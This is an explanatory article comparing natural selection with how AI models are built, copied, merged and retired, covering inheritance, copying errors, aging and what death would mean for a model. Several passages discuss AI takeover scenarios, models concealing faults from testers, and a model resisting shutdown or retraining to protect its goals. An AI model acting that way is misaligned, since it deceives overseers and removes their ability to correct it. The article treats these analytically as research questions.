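# Biological evolution and AI development compared: inheritance, reproduction, death and the drive to compete

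## How natural selection and AI development work

People who try to predict how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will treat humans often look to the history of competition between living things. Organisms compete for food, territory and mates, and humans have displaced many other species. If AI systems resemble organisms in the relevant respects, they might outcompete humans and gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, which writers on AI risk call takeover. The history of life may be irrelevant if AI systems differ from organisms in those respects.

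According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the evolutionary biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels recently wrote about AI risk in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They argue that the debate needs more evolutionary thinking and pays too much attention to the point at which machines reach human-level intelligence.

### Natural selection

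Natural selection is change in a population that happens because some inherited variants leave more copies than others. The usual statement of when it occurs comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, who reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. In a lightly modernised form they are:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in body or behaviour.
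2. Differences in fitness: some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.
3. Inheritance: offspring tend to resemble their parents in these differences.

Fitness here means the number of descendants a variant tends to leave in a given environment, not strength or health. In 1970, Lewontin stated the third condition as a requirement that fitness itself run in families. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains why this requirement is too strong. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects how many offspring its members have.

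A well-known example of natural selection comes from Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos, where Peter and Rosemary Grant studied medium ground finches for decades. The birds' beaks vary in depth, and deep-beaked parents have deep-beaked chicks. In 1977 a drought made small seeds very scarce, and only birds with large beaks could crack the large, thick-husked seeds that remained. According to the Open University's *Natural selection in Darwin's finches*, the population fell from about 1,400 to a few hundred. The average beak measured 9.2 mm before the drought, 9.9 mm among the survivors and about 9.7 mm in the next generation.

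The finches that survived the drought had beaks that exceeded the old average by 0.7 mm, and their offspring kept about 0.5 mm of that gain. Biologists write the relationship as R = h²S, where S is the gap between the selected parents and the population they came from, h² is heritability (roughly, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences), and R is the change in the next generation. The drought figures imply a heritability of about 0.7. Grant and Grant, in *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches*, put it between 0.5 and 0.9 for traits of this kind, so the change in the offspring was roughly what the formula predicts.

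However, the formula works only one step at a time. Grant and Grant found that nobody could have predicted at the start of the study what the finches would be like thirty years later, because the weather kept changing which birds did best. Heavy rain in 1983 favoured plants with small, soft seeds, and birds with smaller beaks then did better. According to *Fluctuating selection*, a paper on such reversals, beaks had roughly returned to their old size within a few years.

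Finches starved in that drought, but selection does not always involve a struggle, as Lewontin says explicitly. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster. Godfrey-Smith works through a similar case, in which type A individuals split in two every day and type B individuals every second day. Starting from one of each, after ten days there are 1,024 of type A and 32 of type B. Type A makes up 97% of the population without having taken anything from type B. Showing that AI systems undergo selection is therefore not enough to show that they will be aggressive.

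The three conditions also don't require variation to be random or selection to be blind, meaning that no one chooses which variants survive and reproduce, though people often associate both with natural selection. A farmer who breeds only from the calmest cows satisfies all three conditions. Godfrey-Smith therefore treats the distinction between natural and artificial selection as unimportant within biology. The distinction matters a good deal in arguments about AI, where much depends on whether selection is blind.

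Natural selection does not require genes, cells or carbon. Lewontin describes experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put a single molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a mixture of its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Nothing in the mixture was alive, but copying mistakes produced variants, and under some conditions a variant multiplied faster than the original. One variant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, it doubled every 2.0 minutes, against 4.1 for the original; without it, both doubled every minute. *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, which applies the same idea to patterns of neural activity, states that a Darwinian process needs only a material that can sustain copying, inherited variation and selection. Computers can meet this requirement. Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015), in *Digital Genesis*,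 trace attempts at digital evolution back to the first years of the digital computer. Whether today's AI models undergo natural selection depends on how people make them.

### How developers make an AI model

Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on neural networks, programs made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight, and the weights determine how the model behaves. Nobody writes them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, describes the stages by which developers produce them.

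Developers first gather an enormous amount of text and other data, much of it from the internet, and clean it by removing duplicates and filtering out harmful material. They then pretrain the model on this data. A language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. The training software measures the error in its predictions and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it, a method called gradient descent. Pretraining covers billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but does not yet behave like a helpful assistant.

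Developers use further training to produce that behaviour. They show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some scores reflect people's preferences. For mathematics and computer code, a program can often check whether the answer is right. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

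Developers also use the tests to decide whether to release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes how the company tests snapshots from several points in training for dangerous abilities, then judges the release candidate in light of the trend. Some developers publish the finished weights for anyone to download, while others keep them and sell access over the internet. Either way, operators load the same weights onto many machines, and each running copy is an instance of the model. Customers can use Claude Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's own platform and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the software directory TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) page. A developer can also offer one set of weights as two products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model,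 with extra safeguards on Fable so that anyone may use it.

Fable 5.2 succeeded Fable 5.1, and according to TrustList, Anthropic has promised not to retire it before 9 November 2027. Newer models may inherit something from older ones, since Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on data that other models had generated. But people at Anthropic chose the data, designed the training and decided what to release.

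Retiring old models is only part of natural selection. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which disease kills more of one type than another and nobody reproduces. The mix of types changes, but selection also requires the survivors to pass on what distinguished them. Similarly, a company that withdraws an unpopular model changes which models are in use, but this is selection in the full sense only if the popular models shape the next generation.

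### Three comparisons with biology

The idea that machines evolve is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler wrote in a New Zealand newspaper that humans were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what dogs and horses are to humans. In the article, *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler added that usefulness to humans had shaped machines as natural selection shaped plants and animals, and that machines still depended entirely on humans to reproduce.

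That letter already combines two comparisons. It treats machines as a rival species and as a population that selection shapes. Later writers have also compared evolution to the training of a single model. These comparisons need different evidence, and much confusion comes from using evidence for one to support another.

The most familiar picture of AI is of a rival species. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion article published in Scientific American in November 2023, argues that evolution would govern machines just as it governs bacteria and animals, once those machines could act on their own and redesign themselves. Species compete when they need the same scarce resources. A forecast of conflict on this basis would have to show that AI systems need what humans need, can get it without human help, and act for themselves rather than for their owners. Their needs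 only partly overlap with those of humans. Data centres use land and electricity, but machines don't need food or, as the article points out, oxygen.

A more modest version of the argument makes no claim about evolutionary laws. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, recounts what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem. The survival of gorillas now depends on humans, a close relative that became more intelligent, and human survival could likewise come to depend on the goodwill of superintelligent machines. The only part of the biological comparison this argument needs is a large gap in ability. It supports the conclusion that humans would be vulnerable, but doesn't establish what goals the machines would have.

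AI models are a population under selection only if they meet Lewontin's conditions. The models must differ, some must gain more copies or successors than others, and the successors must resemble them. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that the conditions do hold and that selection will make AI systems selfish. Boudry and Friederich reply that selection by engineers and customers looks more like domestication, in which humans control who reproduces. Lewontin's conditions cannot settle this dispute because they imply only that some trait will spread, and which one does depends on what gets a model copied more. For example, obedience spreads if customers pay for it, and concealment spreads if the models that get released are the ones that hide their faults from testers.

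The Scientific American article moves between these comparisons without marking the change. It describes two future states run by AI, one devoted to the comfort of its human population and the other to acquiring resources and technology. The acquisitive state grows stronger and may take over its neighbour. The competitors here are states, not models, and it is unclear whether they reproduce, which is why Boudry and Friederich class the growth of empires as a marginal case of natural selection. The scenario could still come true, but economic and military power would be the cause, and evolutionary theory would add little to the explanation.

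The comparison between evolution and training concerns how a single model acquires its abilities and goals. Some engineering methods closely resemble evolution. *Implications From the Analogous Relationship Between Evolutionary and Learning Processes* describes genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, introduce mutations, retain the candidates that perform best and repeat. Engineers have used them to search for good ways of merging several language models into one. Genetic algorithms literally meet Lewontin's conditions, but gradient descent does not, because it repeatedly adjusts one set of weights and involves no population or offspring.

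Evolution and gradient descent share an abstract pattern in which many small changes tied to some measure of success add up to a system that nobody designed part by part. Inferring anything about an AI model's goals from this pattern requires looking at what the measure was. Animals that avoided death left more young, so the tendency to avoid death spread. A model in pretraining gains nothing by surviving, because its score depends only on its predictions. Reinforcement learning uses other scores, so it has to be examined separately.

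### Objections to arguing by analogy

Some critics would rather drop such comparisons. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, argued in 2024 that most analogies in discussions of AI risk do harm because people present them as arguments when they only illustrate a view. He collected examples of experts likening AI to an alien species, an engineered virus or a lion cub that someone tries to raise at home. Each analogy suggests that the speaker has a specific, credible model of how future AI will behave, but often no such model exists.

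Barnett also objects that people choose their analogies for effect. One researcher compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may maul its keeper once it is grown. Barnett asks why the animal should be a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee analogy shows that a carefully raised AI could turn out dangerous, but it gives no reason to think this likely, and a writer who wanted to reassure people could just as reasonably choose the dog. Barnett wants detailed arguments about AI itself instead. One reply is that nobody can examine systems that do not exist yet, so a forecast that claims to avoid analogy usually relies on an unstated one, such as the assumption that present trends will continue. This is a fair objection to Barnett's proposal, but it does not make the chimpanzee analogy more convincing.

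*Darwin in the machine*, Selin Nugen's 2025 article in *AI & Society*, examines evolutionary vocabulary in evolutionary computing, artificial life (the attempt to create lifelike systems in software) and the study of existential risk. Nugen finds that researchers sometimes go beyond drawing inspiration from evolution and recast AI as a non-human species under the same pressures as organisms. This encourages the public to see AI systems as separate, autonomous individuals, and it can spread misconceptions about biology. Nugen would let researchers keep the analogy but asks them to consider its limits and work with other disciplines to correct misinformation. The complaint has some weight, because a phrase like "the next species" leaves out the people at AI companies who choose a model's training data and decide on its release.

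Both criticisms are strongest against the picture of AI as a rival species, where much of the persuasive effect comes from the choice of animal. They are weaker against the claim that AI models form a population under selection, because that claim rests on Lewontin's conditions, and one can check whether each of them holds.

Boudry and Friederich assess how fully a population meets the conditions for natural selection, using a framework called Darwinian spaces that Godfrey-Smith developed in a later book. It places a population along several dimensions, including how faithfully its members copy themselves and how far their success depends on their own features rather than luck. Populations that score high on every dimension are textbook cases of natural selection, and others are marginal. Most computer viruses, for instance, are marginal because they reproduce at different rates but never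 mutate.

AI development differs from textbook natural selection. Developers borrow techniques from their competitors, so a model's features can come from more than one lineage. Engineers can replace a whole design at once, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds by small changes. Boudry and Friederich also note that Hendrycks leaves unclear whether new variation comes from copying errors, like mutations in DNA, or from changes that designers make on purpose.

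## DNA and digital files as carriers of inherited information

DNA and computer files both hold information as long strings of symbols, so one can compare them directly on size, speed and accuracy. How accurately computers copy an AI model largely determines whether new variants come from copying errors or deliberate changes.

### Size and copying speed

DNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical letters. Each letter pairs with one on a second strand, so biologists measure DNA's length in base pairs. Recording one letter out of four takes two bits, so a human genome of 3.1 billion base pairs takes 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. Most human cells carry two such sets, one from each parent.

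A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, fills 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits), roughly 2,500 times as much data as the human genome. A network link that carries 100 billion bits per second can transfer the model in 160 seconds. A human cell takes several hours to copy its DNA before it divides, and a human generation lasts about 30 years.

The difference in size doesn't show that the model is more complex than a person. Much human DNA has little known effect, and engineers can often store each weight in a quarter of the space with only a modest loss of ability. A genome also guides the growth of a body and brain but contains nothing that the brain later learns, while a model's weights are the result of its learning.

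People often don't need to send the whole string. According to *New insights into the generation and role of de novo mutations*, a typical person's genome differs from the standard reference genome at 4.1 to 5.0 million positions. A list of those differences would take up a few tens of megabytes. AI developers use a similar shortcut called an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a large base model behaves. The base itself stays fixed, so anyone who already has it needs only the adapter.

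### Copying errors

Chemical damage to DNA is constant, with possibly more than 100,000 injuries per cell per day, according to *Individual Genetic Heterogeneity*. Cells repair most of these injuries. An injury becomes a mutation only if it changes a DNA letter and the change passes to daughter cells or offspring.

Published mutation rates differ widely because some count errors per cell division and others per generation. The enzymes that copy DNA initially get about one letter in 100,000 wrong. Proofreading and repair then cut the rate to at most one error in ten billion letters (10⁻¹⁰), according to a review that Boudry and Friederich quote. Cells in the rest of the body have higher error rates than the germline, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. *Variation of mutational burden in healthy human tissues suggests non-random strand segregation* estimates 4.37 × 10⁻⁹ errors per base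 pair per division in the colon. Those errors can cause cancer, but children do not inherit them.

In *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference* (2025), Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues sequenced the DNA of a family of 28 people with five technologies. They estimate that each child has 98 to 206 new mutations, about 75 of them changes to a single letter. They put the rate of single-letter changes in the parents' germline at 1.17 × 10⁻⁸ per base pair per generation. Two earlier studies found nearly the same rate, 1.22 × 10⁻⁸ in *Similarities and differences in patterns of germline mutation between mice and humans* and 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ in *Large, three-generation human families reveal post-zygotic mosaicism*.

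The mutation rate per generation is over a hundred times the rate per cell division because many divisions separate a fertilised egg from the eggs or sperm that the adult produces. Porubsky and colleagues traced 81% of the small germline mutations to the father, and found about 1.5 more mutations for each additional year of his age. The usual explanation is that sperm-producing cells keep dividing throughout a man's life.

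Computers make physical errors too. Boudry and Friederich mention faulty equipment, electrical noise and cosmic rays as causes. Engineers commonly require network links to get at most one bit per trillion wrong, which would still allow about 16 wrong bits in a 2-terabyte model. Software catches these errors with a checksum, a short number calculated from the entire file. The receiving computer repeats the calculation, and if the results differ, it fetches the damaged part again. With a 256-bit checksum, the chance that a random error leaves the result unchanged is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

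Cells have no equivalent of a digital file's checksum. Their repair enzymes compare a DNA letter with its partner on the other strand, but no cell checks a finished copy against a summary of the whole genome.

| Copying event | Error rate per symbol | Expected errors in the whole copy |
|---|---|---|
| One germline cell division, two sets of DNA | 10⁻¹⁰ or less | 0.6 or fewer |
| One colon cell division, two sets of DNA | 4.37 × 10⁻⁹ | about 27 |
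| One human generation, single-letter changes | 1.17 × 10⁻⁸ | about 73 |
| 2-terabyte model over a network, unchecked | 10⁻¹² | about 16 |
| The same model with a checksum | practically zero | practically zero |

### Eigen's error threshold

Copying errors limit how much information a lineage can keep. The German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971. Consider a population of self-copying molecules in which one sequence, the master, multiplies σ times as fast as its mutants. The master is L letters long, and each letter has a probability μ of changing when the molecule copies itself. The probability that a copy contains no errors is

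Q = (1 − μ)^L ≈ e^(−μL)

For every copy that a mutant leaves, the master leaves σQ correct copies of itself. The master therefore survives in the long run only if σQ is greater than 1, which means

L < ln σ / μ

Above that length, mutation destroys correct copies faster than selection can replace them. The master disappears even though it still multiplies faster than any of its mutants.

Suppose the master multiplies twice as fast as the mutants (σ = 2) and copying gets one letter in 100 wrong. Since ln 2 is about 0.69, the limit is about 69 letters. A 50-letter master produces a correct copy 61% of the time, so σQ is 1.21 and the master survives. A 100-letter master does so only 37% of the time, so σQ is 0.73 and the master is lost. If copying improves to one error in 10,000 letters, the limit rises to about 6,900. Accuracy matters much more than the master's advantage, because making copying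 ten times as accurate raises the limit tenfold, while increasing σ from 2 to 10 only about triples it.

In the formula, L should count only the letters where a change does harm, and most new human mutations fall elsewhere. Counting every letter would wrongly rule out human beings, because with σ = 2 and the human mutation rate per generation, the limit is about 59 million letters, a small fraction of the genome. Humans also reproduce sexually, so a child can inherit the undamaged part of a parent's genome without the damaged part, which Eigen's molecules could not do.

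For a 2-terabyte model with σ = 2, the error rate would have to stay below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per bit if every bit mattered. The error rate of the unchecked network link in the table is more than 20 times too high. With a checksum, the rate falls far below the threshold, and the model's length places no practical limit on how many times people can copy it.

### Where new variants come from

Natural selection needs variation, which accurate copying of digital files does not supply. A model copied a thousand times in succession is still the same model. With copying alone, selection could change the mix of existing models but could never produce a new one. Variation in AI must therefore come from training, editing, merging or redesign.

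*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes to a model's architecture, its mix of training data and its training on human feedback as the "mutations" of AI. Two training runs of the same recipe will produce somewhat different models by chance, because the weights usually start from random values and the software shuffles the data. But a developer chooses the recipe and usually chooses which result to keep.

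*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) looked for patterns in these changes across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Many were made by fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over several generations.

Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more like each other than like the parent. Random changes would have had the opposite effect, because each sibling would have changed in its own way. The result therefore suggests that different developers tend to change a model in the same direction. For instance, models that supported many languages tended to have descendants that supported only English. The comparison used the models' labels and documentation, not their weights, so it is good evidence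 about what developers want from a model but weaker evidence about how the behaviour of models changes.

A model can also inherit from an older one when developers train it on text the older model wrote, though this is much less accurate than copying weights. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares this kind of inheritance to genetic drift, the loss of rare variants by chance in a small population. The new model is trained on only a limited sample of the old one's output, and anything rare may be missing from that sample.

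In one of Gilestro's experiments, a network learned to draw thirty varieties of handwritten digits, and each later network learned only from its predecessor's drawings. Within fifteen generations, only one variety was left. When real digits made up 10% of the training data, all thirty survived.

Gilestro also derives how much real data a lineage needs to maintain diversity. If each generation receives m real examples among a much larger number of inherited ones, it keeps about 2m/(2m + 1) of the original diversity. One real example per generation preserves two-thirds and ten preserve 95%, however many inherited examples there are. Protecting a particular rare skill takes far more real data than preserving overall diversity. A skill that appears in one real example in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a batch of 10,000.

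Random error affects AI lineages when models learn from each other's output. It mostly removes variants, although some networks also generate things that were not in the predecessors' output they learned from.

### Inheriting what a parent learned

When a finch learns to open an unfamiliar seed, its chicks do not hatch with the skill, because learning changes the bird's brain but not the DNA in its eggs or sperm. In the early nineteenth century, the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held that offspring inherit traits their parents acquire during life. Biologists later rejected this as a general account of heredity.

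Engineers can build Lamarckian inheritance into machines, but it may require an extra step. *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* describes robots that grow from a digital genotype, a code that specifies body and controller. For offspring to inherit what a robot has learned, the system must translate the learned features back into that code. AI models don't need this step, because training changes the weights and people copy the weights directly. Gilestro remarks that a weight file makes this kind of inheritance trivial.

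Later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, though, which cannot happen to a genome. In another of Gilestro's experiments, lineages of small language models learned one new skill per generation for six generations, and each child started from its parent's adapter. To prevent forgetting, every round of training mixed 150 examples of old skills with 300 of the new one. In lineages that did not have to merge with others, accuracy on the first skill rose from 0.85 to 0.88.

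Most models in public use also have weights that don't change during a conversation. What a model learns from a user is lost unless a developer later trains on it. If that happens, every running copy can receive the improvement.

*Instrumental succession* likens pretraining to Lamarckian inheritance because the habits of expression that people acquire during their lives end up in the training text and then in the model's weights. Unlike a human infant, a new model begins with much of what earlier people wrote down.

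Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculate how much inherited learning speeds up adaptation. In their model, the environment is in one of two states each generation, and only individuals whose action suits the state reproduce. If the first state occurs with probability p, a lineage grows fastest when a fraction p of its members choose the action that suits it. A lineage in which a fraction f choose that action loses, in each generation, an expected

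p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

of logarithmic growth compared with the best possible lineage.

With p = 0.7 and f = 0.5 across a population, the loss is about 0.08, so the best possible lineage gains roughly 8% on the others in a typical generation. If one individual in a million already has the right behaviour, selection takes about 170 generations to bring its descendants to half the population. If no individual has it, selection alone can never produce it. When every individual instead learns enough to close half the gap between f and p, and passes the improvement on, f reaches 0.675 after three generations and the loss falls from 8% to less than 0.2%.

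Lo and Zhao prove that inherited learning outpaces selection alone when individuals learn effectively enough, and that agents which also generate and test variants of themselves adapt faster still. Their proofs apply to an idealised population, not to measured AI development. The results do explain why comparisons with the pace of biological evolution can mislead, because training, unlike selection, does not have to wait for a suitable variant to appear and multiply.

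### Borrowing between lineages

In animals, genes pass almost entirely from parent to offspring, so lineages that have separated mostly stay separate. Bacteria, however, can also take up genes from unrelated bacteria, which is called horizontal gene transfer. Antibiotic resistance spreads so quickly partly because a bacterium can acquire a working resistance gene from a distant lineage, even if the right mutation has never occurred in its own.

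AI developers borrow from others by reading competitors' papers, reusing public code, training on other models' output, and merging models by averaging their weights. Gilestro merged three small language models, each with an adapter for a different type of task. The merged model averaged 65% accuracy across the tasks, compared with 59% for the best of the three original models. With larger models, the figures were 87% and 81%.

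Merging can also fail badly. When Gilestro required lineages to merge with one another in every generation, their accuracy fell to 27%, while lineages that never merged reached 80%. Individual merges worked less well when the parents had conflicting habits. For example, if one parent answers a type of question with "yes" or "no" and the other with "1" or "2", the merged model cannot follow both. Long training on different tasks did not by itself cause problems. Direct averaging also requires models with matching structures, so borrowing between very different designs has to go through ideas, code or training data.

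Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when developers share improvements so freely. Suppose one company finds a better training method. If rivals could not copy it, the company's models might displace all others, and their other traits would spread too, including unwanted ones. If rivals adopt the method within months, it spreads without giving the company's models a lasting lead. Selection then has less opportunity to build up a set of traits in one lineage over many generations.

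In their paper on evolution and AI risk, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw nearly the opposite conclusion. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that they expect adapters, merges and public code to accelerate evolution because a system can add a ready-made function. They compare this to gene transfer in bacteria and to the way cancers exploit developmental programs already present in the body's DNA. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes their suggestion that a language model could predict which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that supplies them.

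Borrowing weakens competition between whole lineages, as Boudry and Friederich say, but it helps individual components to spread, and bacteria can evolve quickly and effectively while borrowing many genes. Forecasts about AI depend heavily on whether unwanted traits are copied along with useful ones. Developers can adopt a published training method without copying the character of the model first trained with it. But merging models, or training one on another's output, can copy many traits at once, even if the developer intended to copy only one.

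The carrier affects how quickly and accurately a trait can spread, but doesn't determine which trait it will be. DNA can encode a wolf or a spaniel equally well, and a checksum protects a model's file equally reliably whether the model is deceptive or honest. Faster adaptation doesn't ensure better behaviour either. Lo and Zhao show that when agents improve themselves using a mistaken measure of success, testing more variants leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance continues to rise.

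## Reproduction and death in organisms and AI models

An AI model does not have to age, because people can keep copying its file without error. Most familiar animals do age, which long puzzled biologists because an animal that kept its youthful strength seems likely to leave more descendants than one that declined. Biologists' explanation for aging depends on features that AI models mostly lack.

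### Why organisms age

In the late nineteenth century, the German biologist August Weismann suggested that death benefits the species by clearing away worn-out individuals. In a lecture included in *The Uniqueness of the Individual*, the British biologist Peter Medawar argued that this was circular, because Weismann had assumed that old animals are worn out, which is what he needed to explain.

Medawar started instead from things that never age. In his example, a laboratory owns 1,000 test tubes, and each month its staff accidentally break 10% of them and buy replacements. Old tubes are no more fragile than new ones. After some years, the stock settles at 100 tubes in their first month, 90 in their second, 81 in their third and so on. Only about 28% are a year old or more, and fewer than one in 500 have reached five years.

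Suppose that the tubes reproduce to replace those that break, and that some inherit a defect that shatters them at a certain age. A defect that acts at one month would greatly reduce the number of offspring a tube leaves, but one that acts at five years would hardly matter, because almost none last that long. Selection against harmful traits therefore weakens with age even in a population that does not age, so mutations that cause harm late in life can accumulate.

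The American biologist George Williams (1957), in *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence*, added that selection can actively favour such mutations if they also do some good early in life. Williams imagined a gene that helps bones harden in a growing animal and later hardens its arteries. The gene's overall effect on fitness is

W = (1 + m₁p₁)(1 + m₂p₂) …

where each m is the size of one effect and each p is the share of an individual's expected reproduction that the effect touches. Say the gene raises fitness by 5% across the whole of reproductive life (p = 1) and lowers it by 30% at ages that account for only a tenth of expected reproduction (p = 0.1). Then W = 1.05 × 0.97, or about 1.02, and the gene spreads although the late harm is six times as large as the early benefit.

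A third account is the disposable soma theory, named for the soma, the body apart from the germline. Lemaître, Moorad and colleagues (2024), in *A unified framework for evolutionary genetic and physiological theories of aging*, trace it to the biologist Thomas Kirkwood, who argued that accurate copying and repair take energy that an organism could use for growth and offspring. The germline must be copied accurately because its errors pass to descendants. The body only has to last about as long as the organism is likely to survive accidents and predators, so keeping it in perfect repair may be "a luxury our genes do better to forego". Lemaître and colleagues regard this as a special case of Williams's theory, in which the energy budget links early benefit to late harm.

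Experiments support the trade-off between early reproduction and long life. *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?* (Austad and Hoffman, 2018) describes a study in which biologists randomly killed fruit flies at a high rate in one group and a low rate in another. After 60 generations, flies from the high-mortality group matured earlier and died younger. In roundworms, a mutation in a single gene doubles lifespan but reduces reproduction by 18–23%, mostly early in life. When researchers made these mutants compete with normal worms, the mutants died out within four generations.

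*Evolution favours aging in populations with assortative mating* notes that some species age extremely slowly or not at all, and a minority of biologists still think that natural selection programmed ageing directly. *Integrating evolutionary theory into a framework* mentions one such proposal, in which a limited lifespan helps control disease.

Williams's theory applies only to organisms with a body that is necessary for reproduction but is not itself passed on. It predicts no ageing in lineages of single cells that reproduce by dividing. An AI model is more like these cells than like an animal, because people copy the same weights that produce its output. The chips it runs on wear out, but Williams distinguished ageing from the wear of machines, which repairs can fix. None of the three theories gives a reason to expect a model to decline with time. A model still goes out of date as the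 world changes and rivals improve, much as the finches with large beaks lost their advantage when the rains came.

### The fear of death

Selection is strongest against dying before reproduction, and animals that reacted quickly to danger left more young. They did not necessarily inherit a fear of death itself. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux (2022) argues that mammals inherited "defensive survival circuits", which detect threats and trigger freezing, flight and changes in the body. He thinks the conscious feeling of fear comes from a separate process in the cortex. When people are shown a threatening image too briefly to notice it, their bodies respond but they report no fear. People with damage to the amygdala, a central part of the defensive circuit, can still feel emotions under some conditions. Other neuroscientists think the same circuits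 produce both the feeling and the behaviour.

These circuits respond to particular dangers. Cognition and Culture's *Is terror management theory dying?* quotes a passage that gives the example of salmon, which might fear predators "but almost certainly not death". The passage concludes that it makes no sense to speak of a general survival instinct.

Fearing death itself requires a concept of death. According to *Mortality Awareness*, the philosopher Susana Monsó holds that the minimal concept is that a dead thing no longer functions and that this change is irreversible. The full adult human concept also includes knowing that death is inevitable and will happen to oneself. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró argue in *Death is common, so is understanding it* (2020) that the minimal concept needs little cognitive complexity, so other animals may well have it. Humans combine the full concept with the old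 defensive reactions, and people usually call this combination fear of death.

The strength of the inherited part of the fear of death depends on how much it helped ancestors survive. *Development of a psychobiological nosology for fear and frustration* reports that domestication may have reduced fearfulness, because humans shield their animals from many threats. A language model has no ancestors that escaped from predators, but it learned the concept of this fear from the writing of people who feared death, and it can describe the fear fluently. Whether it also acts to avoid being shut down has to be tested by experiment.

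### What would count as birth and death for a model

When an animal dies, its body stops working, its memories are lost and it can no longer reproduce. For an AI model, one of these losses can happen without the others.

| Event | What stops | What can remain | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instance ends | One running copy | The weights, other instances, a record of the conversation | Yes |
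| A developer withdraws the model | All public use | The stored weights | Yes, while a copy exists |
| A developer retrains the model | Some of the old behaviour | The old weights, if the developer kept them | Only if they did |
| Someone deletes every copy of the weights | Everything the model learned | The training recipe, the data, text the model wrote | No |

Under Monsó's minimal concept of death, only the last event is clearly a death. Even repeating the training run would produce a somewhat different model, because of the chance effects described earlier. Ending an instance is more like losing a skin cell, except that the instance may contain the only copy of a conversation.

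Retraining is the hardest case to compare with death. It can resemble human learning, which nobody calls death, but a developer can also use it to remove a goal. If a model cared about a goal, retraining could be worse for that goal than withdrawing the model. Someone might restart a stored model with its goal intact, whereas a retrained model would keep running and work towards something else.

Birth can likewise refer to a model's weights or to a running instance. A training run produces new weights, while starting an instance runs another copy of existing ones. Anyone who applies Lewontin's conditions has to choose which kind of birth to count. Popular models have enormous numbers of short-lived instances, but those instances add no inherited variation. New models do vary, but there are far fewer of them, and people decide whether to make each one.

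### Mortal and immortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, attributes the difference between models and animals to their hardware. In a digital computer, software is separate from the machine that runs it. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton calls such computation immortal because the same model can run on different machines. He said in a 2025 talk, summarised on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, that a model can survive the total destruction of its hardware if its connection strengths are stored somewhere.

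Separating software from hardware uses a lot of energy. A digital chip must make every signal an unmistakable 0 or 1, and it keeps moving weights between memory and processor. An analog chip could represent a unit's activity as a voltage and a weight as an electrical conductance. The current is then the product of the two, so the circuit itself does the multiplication. But no two analog chips are quite alike, so weights that suit one will work badly on another. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal because the knowledge dies with the hardware. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues for building such machines because they would use substantially less energy and cost less to make.

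Kirkwood's theory describes a similar trade-off, in which bodies save energy by tolerating errors that eventually kill them. Digital computers avoid this by spending energy to keep their computations exact.

A mortal machine could still teach a younger one by having it imitate the older machine's outputs, but Hinton describes this as slow and painful. Mortal machines are also hard to train because backpropagation, the usual way of working out how each weight contributed to an error, requires an accurate description of what the hardware computed, which a quirky analog chip does not provide. Hinton says no procedure yet found for analog hardware scales as well as backpropagation.

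Immortal models can share what they learn much more directly. Suppose n identical copies, all with weights w, each process a different batch of data, and copy i calculates that its weights should change by Δᵢ. The training software averages the changes and gives every copy the same new weights:

w_new = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n

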